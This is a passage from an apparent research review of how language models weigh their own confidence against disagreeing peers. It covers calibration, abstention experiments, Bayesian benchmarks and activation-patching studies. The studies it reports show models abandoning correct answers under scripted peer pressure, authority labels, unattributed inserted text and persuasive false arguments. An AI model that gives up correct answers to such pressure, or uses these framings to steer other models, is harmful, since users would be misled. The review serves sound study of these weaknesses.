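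If this holds widely, a model's high rating of its first answer is little reason to keep that answer when peers disagree. But the control covered only one model of 3 billion parameters and one dataset. The selection of cases is a bigger limitation, because Zhao and colleagues had set aside the questions on which inserting the correct answer *raised* confidence. When they analysed those separately, they found a different circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first. So some part of the network does raise the rating when the answer is right, at least on some questions. The first circuit is only one contributor to reported confidence, and the whole process may track correctness better than that circuit does.

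Damping the first circuit brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. The average gap between them, called calibration error, fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen on one dataset. The ratings may be no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since a model that is usually wrong can reduce this error just by lowering every rating. One baseline in Kyriakou and colleagues' study did not use the question at all and had a calibration error of only 0.04, but its AUROC was 0.50, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

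### Whether the model acts on its confidence

A confidence signal could predict a model's errors well without influencing what the model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such a signal by giving them the option not to answer. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to test GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

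In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match actual accuracy, and asked for a confidence rating in a separate prompt. In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, which the models were to choose if they saw no clearly correct answer.

GPT-4o chose the fifth option, abstaining, 56.6% of the time, and its earlier confidence helped predict when. With each additional 0.1 of confidence, the chance of abstaining fell by about 12 percentage points. This effect was roughly ten times larger than that of the question's general difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. Because the confidence was measured using a prompt with no option to abstain, it can't simply be a by-product of the decision to abstain. The two could still share a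 cause, so the researchers then used steering.

The third phase used Gemma, since steering requires access to the activations. The researchers took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred it only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two groups differed in confidence but not accuracy. The researchers used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a steering direction, adding it to or subtracting it from the residual stream on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

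This is a large causal effect, but what the direction represents is less certain. The researchers selected the questions by the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining (option 5), so the direction may represent confidence in the answer or, in part, a tendency to choose option 5. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it represents confidence because their statistical analysis attributes 67% of the effect to probability moving from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so almost anything that reduced abstention would have to move probability in this way. A direction built from the first phase, where abstaining was impossible, would have been a cleaner test.

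In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, while its first-phase confidence still predicted its choices. The fitted rule for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is approximately

threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o's was only about 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction told it to answer. The model used its confidence, but with a strong bias towards caution. The bias and the weight on confidence both differed between models, and Gemma barely responded to the thresholds until the researchers reworded the prompt.

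Reported confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at separating correct answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, activations just before the answer predicted both measures, and each measure captured only part of the information in those activations. A richer internal state therefore seems to underlie both measures.

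However, the same activations did not separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones any better than answer probability did (AUROC of 0.59 against 0.62). Gemma used its confidence to decide whether to answer, and the researchers found no sign that it also used hidden knowledge of whether it was right.

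## How disagreement changes confidence, and how far confidence protects an answer

A model that uses its confidence to decide whether to answer could also use it to decide whether to keep an answer when others disagree. It would keep answers it is nearly certain of and give up those that are close to guesses. Judging whether models do this well requires a standard for how much they should respond to disagreement.

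### What an ideal reasoner would do

Take a question with two options. A model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. The odds on the model's answer start at 80 to 20, or 4. If that answer is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of picking the other option, and if it is wrong, a 70% chance. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two chances:

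new odds = 4 × (0.3 / 0.7) = 1.71

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 63%, so an ideal reasoner becomes less sure but keeps its answer. Each further independent adviser who disagrees multiplies the odds by the same ratio. A second brings confidence down to 42% and a third to 24%, so the ideal reasoner should switch answers.

Advisers are "independent" if one's mistakes do not make another's more likely. Three copies of one model that always answer alike count as one adviser, so confidence stays at 63%. Different language models fall between independent advisers and identical copies, because they learn from much of the same text and share some of their mistakes.

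With one adviser and two options, the calculation reduces to keeping the answer if confidence in it is higher than the adviser's accuracy.

A flip always produces a wrong answer, but it can still be reasonable. Most peer tests, including the one by Qu and colleagues, do not tell the model how accurate its peers are, so they cannot show that giving up a right answer was unreasonable. If a model assumed that six peers were independent and each right 70% of the time, their unanimous disagreement on a two-option question should lower its confidence from 99% to 38%. With more options, their agreement on one answer would count for more, because independent mistakes would tend to scatter over several wrong answers.

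Whether deferring to peers helps a model depends on how often the peers are right. *Geometric Parrots* tested ten hosted models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about images in September 2026. When three scripted peers agreed on a wrong answer, the share of right answers lost rose by 9.9 to 61.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Real answers from other models did much less damage. They had no clear effect on right answers for five of the ten models and raised the share lost by more than ten points for only one. They also raised the share of wrong answers corrected by 8.7 to 34.9 points. Tests in which scripted peers all give the same wrong answer therefore overstate the harm from seeing other models' answers in ordinary use.

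Whether peers mislead a model more than they correct it also varies with the experiment. Qu and colleagues found four small open models easier to mislead than to correct. Compared with a split group, unanimous wrong peers raised the flip rate from 15.6% to 62.9%, while unanimous correct peers raised beneficial revisions only from 32.7% to 51.5%. In *Geometric Parrots*, scripted agreement had a larger effect on all ten models when it was correct. Its peers gave a justification, whereas those in Qu and colleagues' experiment gave only an answer, which may not be enough to help a model with a question it could not solve. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the questions a model first gets wrong tend to be harder than the ones it gets right.

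### Advisers whose accuracy the model knows

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the worked example, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had answered the same question. The other model was fictional, and its answer either matched Gemma's first answer, differed from it, or was blanked out.

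The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer. After recording Gemma's confidence in that answer, they left it in the conversation in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. The replacement removed every trace of the answer, which would be impossible with human subjects because they would remember answering.

Confidence here means the probability Gemma gave an answer, rescaled to match its actual accuracy as closely as possible. Confidence after the advice still refers to the *first* answer, even if Gemma had abandoned it. The adviser opposed both right and wrong first answers, and roughly a quarter of first answers were wrong, so the switches include corrections as well as changes from right to wrong.

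When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched answers 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Gemma never switched when its first answer was visible and the adviser either agreed or had its answer blanked out.

Three further experiments examined this attachment to a visible answer:

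- **Copying.** On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the researchers displayed the wrong option as if Gemma had chosen it. Gemma changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the display showed its real answer. It was therefore not just repeating the text in front of it.
- **Prompt against memory.** A visible answer might win because text in the prompt outweighs facts learned in training. The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the answer and the facts were in the text. The attachment was about as strong as before.
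- **Ownership.** When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, the attachment disappeared. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

The last result fits poorly with the cue-following account, under which the model should move toward an answer in the prompt regardless of who is said to have given it. However, the researchers changed more than the name of the source. They also told the model that the other model's accuracy was unknown.

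### Too much weight on opposing advice

On a question with two options, an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so an ideal reasoner would ignore it. But when Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, this adviser's disagreement made it give up half of the answers it had held with a confidence of 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the confidence at which Gemma gave up half its answers rose to 0.92 and 0.96, compared with ideal thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70. In effect, Gemma treated the 50% adviser as if it were 77% accurate, and the 70% adviser as if it were 96% accurate.

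Gemma switched its answer almost every time when its confidence was below those thresholds, but quickly became resistant to switching as its confidence rose above them. Kumaran and colleagues could fit these curves only for the three least accurate advisers, because Gemma nearly always switched when the adviser was more accurate.

They also compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence by 2.58 times the prescribed amount, while supporting advice changed it by 1.10 times, close to the ideal. In the worked example, the ideal drop from 80% to 63% is about 17 points. Multiplying that by 2.58 gives a drop of about 43 points, to 37%, so the model switches when it should have kept its answer. This calculation is only illustrative, because 2.58 summarises many advisers and levels of confidence, and Gemma's changes did not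 vary with its initial confidence as Bayes' rule predicts.

When the model could see its first answer, opposing advice still had 2.0 times its ideal weight, once the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer. In the example, that would mean a drop of 34 points and a boost of about 20, leaving about 66%. This is close to the ideal 63% only because the two errors nearly cancel out. The table suggests that something similar happened in both Gemma models. Its last two columns give the average gap, after opposing advice, between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal.

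| Model | Switched, first answer hidden | Switched, first answer visible | Weight of opposing advice (ideal = 1), hidden | Gap from ideal, hidden | Gap from ideal, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | −0.31 | −0.25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – |

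OpenAI did not make o1-preview's probabilities available, so we know only whether it switched answers. Seeing its first answer hardly protected GPT-4o when the adviser disagreed, though the model almost never switched when its own answer was visible and the adviser's was blanked out. A strong tendency to keep a visible answer can therefore offer little protection against disagreement.

The pattern extended beyond questions about latitude. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using Gemma's initial confidence, the advice it received and whether it could see its first answer. The same fitted model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems.

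It is unclear why models give opposing advice so much weight. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, but they point out that a tendency to please would, by itself, also make a model overweight advice that agrees with it. They did not test models without such training.

Models overweight other people's views in some settings and underweight them in others. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a clue of their own and the verdicts of one to three advisers. The clue and each verdict had the same stated reliability. In a medical scenario (67% reliability) and an investment scenario (70%), the models gave every source less than its ideal weight. In a legal scenario (55%), they gave the advisers more than 1.55 times the ideal weight and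 their own clue 0.81 times.

One likely reason for the difference is that the prompt told these models how reliable their own evidence was, and they reasoned step by step before deciding. Gemma had to rely on what it remembered about a city and had no figure for how reliable that memory was. Both studies found that weak advice moved models more than it should have.

### How much protection confidence gives

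Several experiments with unanimous wrong peers confirm that confidence offers some protection. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model answer last in a group of up to ten participants, after all the others had given the same wrong answer. They used only factual questions that the model answered correctly alone, and did not show it its earlier answer. On MMLU, in all four open models they tested, the answers a model never gave up at any group size had started with higher probabilities than those it gave up at least once. The same was true on PopQA, a set of open-ended questions, where they measured confidence by how consistently the model answered when asked repeatedly.

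Zhu and colleagues also found that Llama-3-8B conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 across 57 subjects. This is probably partly because lucky guesses make up a larger share of the right answers in harder subjects.

These results show that confidence matters, but they don't measure how well it predicts what will happen to a single answer. Hu and Qu measured this as an AUROC for each combination of six open models and seven datasets. The median was only 0.62, and the values ranged from below chance to about 0.9.

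The models abandoned many answers even when their confidence was very high. When the prompt repeated a wrong answer without naming a speaker, they abandoned 77% of the right answers they had held with confidence below 0.9, and still abandoned 52% to 70% of those above 0.99. The three peers in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment flipped about three quarters of the answers, all of which had started with confidence above 0.8.

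How much protection confidence gives depends heavily on the model. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, measured what they call the confidence margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer the peers will push. They recorded it before any pressure, then had three agents agree on the wrong answer, in either mild or aggressive terms. Their fitted curves for three open models differ in shape:

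- Qwen2.5-7B still complied more than 60% of the time under aggressive group pressure when its margin was close to 1, the maximum.
- InternLM3-8B complied often at low margins but almost never above 0.6.
- Llama-3.1-8B complied less and less as its margin rose, with no sharp threshold.

Zhang and Chen excluded questions so easy that social pressure could not change the model's answer, so their curves may understate how well confidence protects the answers a model knows best. Still, Qwen2.5-7B's result fits with other evidence. In tests by Qu and colleagues, unanimous wrong peers flipped 95.5% of its correct answers, but only 18.4% of the correct answers from Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size.

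Zhang and Chen also argue that whether a model complies depends on how the right answer's lead over the wrong one before the pressure compares with how much the pressure raises the wrong answer's score. A linear rule based on these two quantities separated compliance from resistance in 73–90% of cases, depending on the model. This result describes changes of answer more than it predicts them, because the rise is measured in the same prompt in which the model complies or resists. If the right answer's score did not change, the model would comply exactly when the rise exceeded the lead, so part of the rule's success is arithmetic.

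### Why 0.99 may not mean near certainty

The thresholds in these papers are not on a common scale. Hu and Qu use the model's probabilities as they are, whereas Kumaran and colleagues rescaled theirs because Gemma was overconfident. Their method divides the scores behind the probabilities by a constant called the temperature, which they set to 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B. With two options, this has a simple effect on the odds:

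rescaled odds = (original odds)^(1/3.3)

A probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Rescaling reduces those odds to about 4 to 1, or 80%, which is where the worked example starts. Gemma gave up half its answers to a coin-toss adviser at a rescaled confidence of 0.77, which corresponds to an original probability of about 0.98.

The right temperature differs between models and kinds of question, so this conversion does not apply directly to Hu and Qu's six models. But if those models were similarly overconfident, many of their answers above 0.99 had a real chance of being wrong, and giving them up was more reasonable than it looks. Even so, a model with 80% confidence in its answer should switch only if the source of the other answer is more than 80% accurate. A bare statement in the prompt provides no evidence of such accuracy, and repeating it six times adds none.

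Probabilities also hide differences near the top of the scale. Zhang and Chen note that a moderate lead and an enormous one can both produce a probability margin of almost 1. Two answers that look equally certain may therefore take very different amounts of pressure to overturn, which may be one reason initial confidence predicts flips so poorly.

These experiments mostly used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The best available evidence on current hosted models is indirect, because it concerns question difficulty rather than the model's confidence. *Geometric Parrots* asked models five questions about each image, ranging from direct observation to reasoning about a changed scene, and had a user challenge the answers. Grok 4.6 abandoned 2.3% of its correct answers to the simplest questions and 26.4% to the hardest. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned between 66% and 71% at every level.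 If models are more confident about what they can see directly, that confidence protected Grok's answers but not Claude Sonnet 5's.

### What happens to confidence when an answer flips

Hu and Qu found that when a model gave up a right answer, it was usually confident in the wrong answer that replaced it. Across all flips in their experiment, the model initially gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90 and the wrong answer that the prompt pushed an average of 0.06. After the flip, it gave the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92, and in 77% of flips this probability was above 0.9.

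| Average probability, flips only | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The original, correct answer | 0.90 | 0.08 at most |
| The wrong answer that the prompt pushed | 0.06 | about 0.85 |
| Whichever answer the model currently gives | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The pushed answer ends slightly below 0.92 because some flips landed on a different wrong option. These figures cover only the questions where the model flipped, so they don't measure the average effect of disagreement. Across all questions, a repeated wrong answer not attributed to any speaker gained an average of only 0.21. That average includes questions the model initially got wrong, where the pushed answer was already its own and had less room to gain.

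Hu and Qu add that recalibration does not bring the original answer back. Rescaling the final probabilities left the chosen answer unchanged in every case, as it had to, because changing the temperature makes the probabilities more or less extreme but never alters their order. It is more useful to know that the wrong answer has moved into first place, usually by a wide margin.

This shows that a flip is not normally a near tie, at least in these models. It doesn't distinguish override from replacement, because answer probability describes only the output. The last layers could produce a confident wrong output whether or not the earlier layers still carried the right answer.

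Reported confidence, by contrast, barely changes. Qu and colleagues asked four of the same models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10 before and after seeing their peers' answers. When unanimous wrong peers caused a model to flip its answer, its rating fell by only 0.46 points on average. The change ranged from −0.97 for Mistral-7B to +0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of the apparent contradiction arises because the numbers refer to different answers. The first rating is for the old answer and the second is for the new one, so the change in rating corresponds to the last row of the table, where probability also hardly changes. Kumaran and colleagues found the fall from 0.90 to 0.08 or less by continuing to measure the original answer after the model had dropped it. A model's rating of its current answer does not show that fall.

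The way models produce confidence ratings may also keep those ratings high after a model changes its answer. The circuit that Zhao and colleagues found would support the new answer just as it supported the old one, though they did not test it during peer disagreement.

Confidence ratings can change a great deal, but not necessarily when answers change. In another experiment by Qu and colleagues, some peers gave an answer, half of them right and half wrong, while the rest said things like "I am not sure about this one."

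| Peers giving an answer, out of six | Models changed their answer | Average change in reported confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | −2.93 |
| 2 | 31.2% | −0.90 |
| 4 | 31.5% | −0.54 |
| 6 | 34.9% | −0.33 |

Reported confidence fell most when all six peers were unsure, even though the models changed their answers least in that condition. The ratings may partly follow the tone of the peers' messages, much as answers follow their content under the cue-following account. If so, a model could give up a right answer among confident peers and report almost no loss of confidence, or keep its answer among hesitant peers and report much less confidence in it.

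## Whether the peers matter or only the repeated answer

A peer-pressure prompt tells the model that somebody disagrees with it and shows it a wrong answer, often six times. Either could make the model change its answer, and most experiments vary the two together. Separating them requires removing the peers from the prompt but keeping their answer.

### The same answer with nobody giving it

Hu and Qu did this with six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. After the model's first answer, they inserted six lines asserting the wrong option that the model had found most plausible. In the control version, each line read "The answer is B", under a heading that mentioned only text that had "appeared before your final answer". In the other versions, numbered persons, named peers or a panel of expert professors gave the same answer, in the same number of lines and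 at the same place in the conversation. A parallel set of prompts asserted the correct answer, to measure beneficial revisions.

| Who gives the answer | Flips, when the lines are wrong | Beneficial revisions, when the lines are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers ("Alice: I'm fairly sure…") | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

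The bare lines flipped about as many correct answers as the named peers did, and more than the numbered persons did. A plain request to double-check flipped only 10.3% of correct answers.

The lines do have to name an answer that the model could give. When they named option E on a question with options A to D, the flip rate fell to 15.2%. When they named an available option, wording each line differently hardly changed the flip rate (65.9%), so the models were not just reacting to verbatim repetition. Hussain and Nielbo found a related pattern in tests with peers, where models that abandoned their answer tended to switch to the one the group named instead of spreading across the remaining options. Disagreement therefore both leads models to drop their first answer and supplies the one they switch to.

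Outside multiple choice, the effect of bare text is smaller than it looks. When Hu and Qu hid the options from two of the models, bare text flipped 75.4% of their correct answers. But a plain request to reconsider flipped about 49%, so the text accounts for about 26 percentage points.

Models rarely mention the inserted text when asked why they changed their answer. In the version without a speaker, 95.0% of their explanations gave reasons related to the question, and 2.9% cited people or a consensus that did not appear in the prompt.

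### How much is left for the speaker

Only the expert panel produced clearly more flips than bare text, by 12.9 percentage points. That difference is 16% of the flips that occurred with the panel, or 19% after subtracting the 10.3% that a plain re-ask produces. For named peers the difference is 0.3 points, less than 1% of flips, and for numbered persons it is negative.

The models vary widely around these averages. The panel's extra flips make up about a third of the total in Gemma-2-9B and 30% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only about 4% in Qwen2.5-7B. Bare text had already flipped 91.8% of Qwen's correct answers, so adding a speaker could flip few more.

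The subtraction also assumes that the effects of the text and the speaker are additive. Even when the text alone is enough to flip an answer, it may not be what causes the flip when a speaker is also present.

Another experiment varied the number of lines, using only Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two of the datasets. Each figure is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

| Who gives the wrong answer | 1 line | 2 lines | 3 lines | 6 lines |
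|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the same bare line each time) | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| A different named speaker each time | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

One unattributed statement moved these models far more than one named speaker did, perhaps because it reads like an answer key rather than one speaker's opinion. The 91.6% doesn't measure the effect of repetition, because the statement appears only once, and it isn't the share of flips that text explains.

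Extra copies of the line made it less effective. This fits poorly with Hu and Qu's working hypothesis that models count each repetition as new evidence. They suggest that many identical lines start to look like a disturbance in the prompt. The flip rates also vary between tests. In another test on the same two models and datasets, six bare lines flipped 97.0% of correct answers, compared with 74.7% here, so it is safer to compare results within one test than across tests.

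Repetition did have a strong effect when the prompt contained both answers. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models had no stored answers. When a government source and a social media user each supplied one table, most models favoured the government source. Adding a second copy of the user's table, attributed to a second user, moved the average preference by 34 points towards the users. A second copy attributed to the same user moved it by 30 points. Attributing a single copy to two users moved it by only 6. The models responded much more to the number of copies than to the number of sources.

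### Evidence that the source matters

The source still matters. Hu and Qu compared six lines that were identical except for the description in front. The line described as a retrieved reference flipped 98.9% of correct answers, the one attributed to a person flipped 91.5%, and even the one labelled an "unrelated random string" flipped 52.0%. Hu and Qu conclude that whether the text reads as evidence matters more than whether a human said it.

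Labels can matter when they say nothing about reliability. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told 12 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters that they belonged to a group, then showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong letter. Without group labels, the models adopted the peers' answer on 13.3% of questions they had answered correctly alone. The labels changed this as follows:

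| Division into groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The meaningless colours had the largest effect, a fourfold difference for the same wrong letter. That contradicts the simplest cue-following account, in which it doesn't matter who is said to hold an answer. Neither the reduction for human peers nor the increase for peers from the model's own family was statistically significant.

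A correct ally made Asch's subjects conform less, but the models conformed more when the ally came from the other group and the wrong majority came from their own. Averaged over the three divisions, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason before answering halved conformity in the condition without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the label effects.

Soffer and colleagues did not test a version without peers, so they could not measure how often the text alone would have produced the same wrong answers. They also leave open whether the models represent group membership or only associate a label with an expected answer.

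Authority labels also have an effect. Qu and colleagues tested this by giving some peers in a group of six a title such as "research director". Adding one title to a split group, with the answers unchanged, raised flips from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered beneficial revisions from 32.7% to 30.4%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, a title added only 2.1 points. Going from one titled peer to five had a larger effect, raising the rate at which models switched to the titled peers' answer by about 30 points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. However, this increase combines authority with headcount, because the untitled peers always backed the opposing answer and each extra title therefore moved one more peer to the titled side.

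Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, isolated the effect of authority better by changing only who a one-paragraph note to Qwen3.5-27B was attributed to. Attributing a wrong answer to the session organiser or a named professor, instead of "another participant", raised the error rate by at least 10 points. The error rates for the two authorities differed by less than two points.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* tested the effect of social consequences by asking models to vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room, a question with no right answer. Four of six models followed their peers more often when the ballot was named rather than anonymous. In Llama-3.1-70B, naming the ballot and saying that the peers had seen the room changed activations in different directions up to about layer 25. But the two changes came from different sentences,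 one about ballots and one about walls and lighting, and this alone could explain the difference without a separate mechanism for social pressure.

### Second thoughts, stances and reasons

Peers in a real debate give reasons as well as answers, and models also change their answers without any input from peers. To separate these causes of change, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 exam questions. On the 1,040 usable questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, always starting from its original answer. It reconsidered alone in the first, saw the other copies' answers in the second, and saw both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

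In 37% of 5,200 cases, the model changed its answer on reconsideration alone. In 29.3% of the remaining cases, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the answers. In another 487, it switched only after seeing the reasoning.

| What first changed the answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
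| Seeing peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

About half of the 913 flips in the table did not require peers. This share is specific to the sample, since copies of one model disagree on the questions where that model is least steady. The method also attributes to reconsideration every answer that changed without peers, including any that peers would have changed anyway. Rates vary widely among other models on the same benchmark, with reconsideration alone changing 12% of answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% from Qwen3-Plus. The 295 flips after seeing peers' answers don't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the text, because Hao and colleagues did not include a version that showed the answers without peers.

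A plausible but false argument can make a model more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. On 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, and 87.0% when the peer added such an argument. The argument also raised adoption from 20.0% to 37.2% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% in Qwen3-Plus.

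Ni found a similar effect on questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise got wrong only about 1% of the time. A bare note just before the answer raised the error rate to 21.7%, and a false argument in the same place raised it to 40.4%. The same argument raised it to 67.2% when placed before the question, although a bare note caused fewer errors there. The text's content and position can matter more than the name attached to it.

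### Which answer the group gives

Most of the evidence so far comes from small open models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent closed models in October, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They set out to study conformity without relying on social pressure, by measuring how a model's answers are distributed when it is asked the same question many times. However, their prompt still lists answers from "Participant 1", "Participant 2" and so on, so their experiment cannot replace Hu and Qu's control.

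Each model first filled the blank in a sentence 100 times. One sentence describes Anna, who can't shake a feeling of ____ when she sees trigonometry problems on her midterm. The model then chose between its favourite word and an alternative (with two filler options), first alone and then after up to ten participants had all picked the alternative. The measure is the change in how often the model picks it:

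shift = share choosing the alternative with participants − share choosing it alone

In 100 trials without other participants, GPT-6 Sol preferred "dread" and never chose "anxiety". It chose "anxiety" 96 times when five other participants had chosen it, but never followed them when they chose "excitement".

The same pattern appears across the six models and ten sentences. With ten participants, the average shift was 49 points towards another word the model often wrote itself, 30 towards an unused word of nearly the same meaning, 24 towards one of partly similar meaning, and 0 towards one of very different meaning. Going from five participants to ten changed little.

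Both "dread" and "anxiety" fit, so switching from one to the other is not a flip. The distant words are the most like wrong answers, and the models hardly moved toward them. This agrees with Kawada and Kellis's theory, in which a proposed answer gains most when the model already finds it plausible. A hundred trials cannot distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million, so "anxiety" and "excitement" may have had very different starting probabilities even though the model chose neither.

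Hu and Qu's small models were much less selective. Asserting a random wrong option instead of the most plausible one lowered their flip rate only from 66.5% to 60.7%. Stronger models may be better at rejecting implausible answers, but choosing a word for a sentence is also unusually easy for a language model. *Geometric Parrots* found that scripted peers did flip correct answers from current hosted models on harder questions about images.

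### Stored knowledge against the prompt

When Hu and Qu removed the peers, most of the flips remained. These flips involve a conflict between what the model learned in training and what its prompt contains, rather than the contest between the model's confidence and its peers that the word "override" suggests. Developers often want models to follow the prompt in such conflicts, which is why they supply retrieved documents. A model that abandons a correct answer because of an unattributed line may be applying a generally useful habit to a false text.

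Text in the prompt can also protect an answer. When Ni placed a correct worked solution before the wrong note, Qwen3.5-27B abandoned far fewer correct answers, whether the prompt presented the solution as the model's own or as another participant's. Kumaran and colleagues had found that attribution did matter for Gemma, whose tendency to keep a visible answer disappeared when the prompt credited that answer to another model. Ni's solutions included the reasoning, while Gemma's prompt showed only an answer, which may explain the difference. Replaying a *wrong* solution also protected errors, reducing the share that a bare correct note could fix from 80% to 23%.

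The override account could still hold in a narrower form, in which the right answer remains in the activations but the model outputs the asserted one, whether or not there are peers to defer to. This version doesn't assume any wish to agree. Studies of activations also need a different baseline. If only the run with peers has the wrong answer in its prompt, comparing it with a run without peers mixes the effect of the peers with the effect of that answer. A direction labelled "conformity" might then mostly represent the answer itself, such as the letter B. To isolate what the peers add, the comparison run has to contain the same answer without attributing it to anyone.

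## Where in the network the answer is overturned

For a wrong answer from peers to change the model's reply, information about that answer must move from the peers' part of the prompt to the position where the model produces its reply. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced this route in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their comparison prompts contained only the question, so the results do not separate the effect of the peers from the effect of the wrong answer appearing in the prompt.

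### From the peers' text to the answer letter

The experiment used 400 multiple-choice questions on history, government and philosophy that the model answers correctly and confidently on its own. For each question, the researchers picked one wrong option, and three other small models each wrote two or three persuasive sentences for it. The prompt then stated that all three models agreed and ended with "The correct answer is (" so that the model would next give a letter. The model saw the question and the peers' answers together, without an earlier answer of its own in the conversation, so a flip here means that its answer changed between separate runs with and without the peers.

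The peers flipped 75.75% of the answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo measured flips in the activations rather than the printed letters, counting one when the vector at layer 25 was closer to the typical vector for the wrong letter than to the one for the right letter. About one in five of the peers' texts accidentally argued for the right answer. On the 264 questions without such texts, the flip rate was 85.2%.

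To find which layers overturn the answer, the researchers patched one layer at a time at the last position, where the model produces its answer letter. The peers had lowered the average probability of the right answer by 0.764, and patching recovered the following amounts of that drop.

| Layer patched | Gain in probability of the right answer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
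| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 or later | about 0.74 | 97% |

A patch at layer 12 fails because it changes only the last position. The peers' text still occupies earlier positions, and attention heads in later layers attend to it again. A patch at layer 18 works because hardly any information that affects the answer reaches the last position after that layer. The wrong answer therefore reaches the last position mostly between layers 14 and 18. The network may well process the peers' text before layer 14, at positions the patch does not change.

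Kumarappan and Mujoo then restored the output of only the attention heads or only the MLP in a given layer. Restoring attention raised the probability of the right answer by 0.230 at layer 14 and by 0.547 at layer 17, while restoring the MLP had no detectable effect at any layer from 14 to 18. This fits the architecture, in which only attention moves information between positions. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers, and so did Llama on science and mathematics questions.

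### The heads that carry the letter

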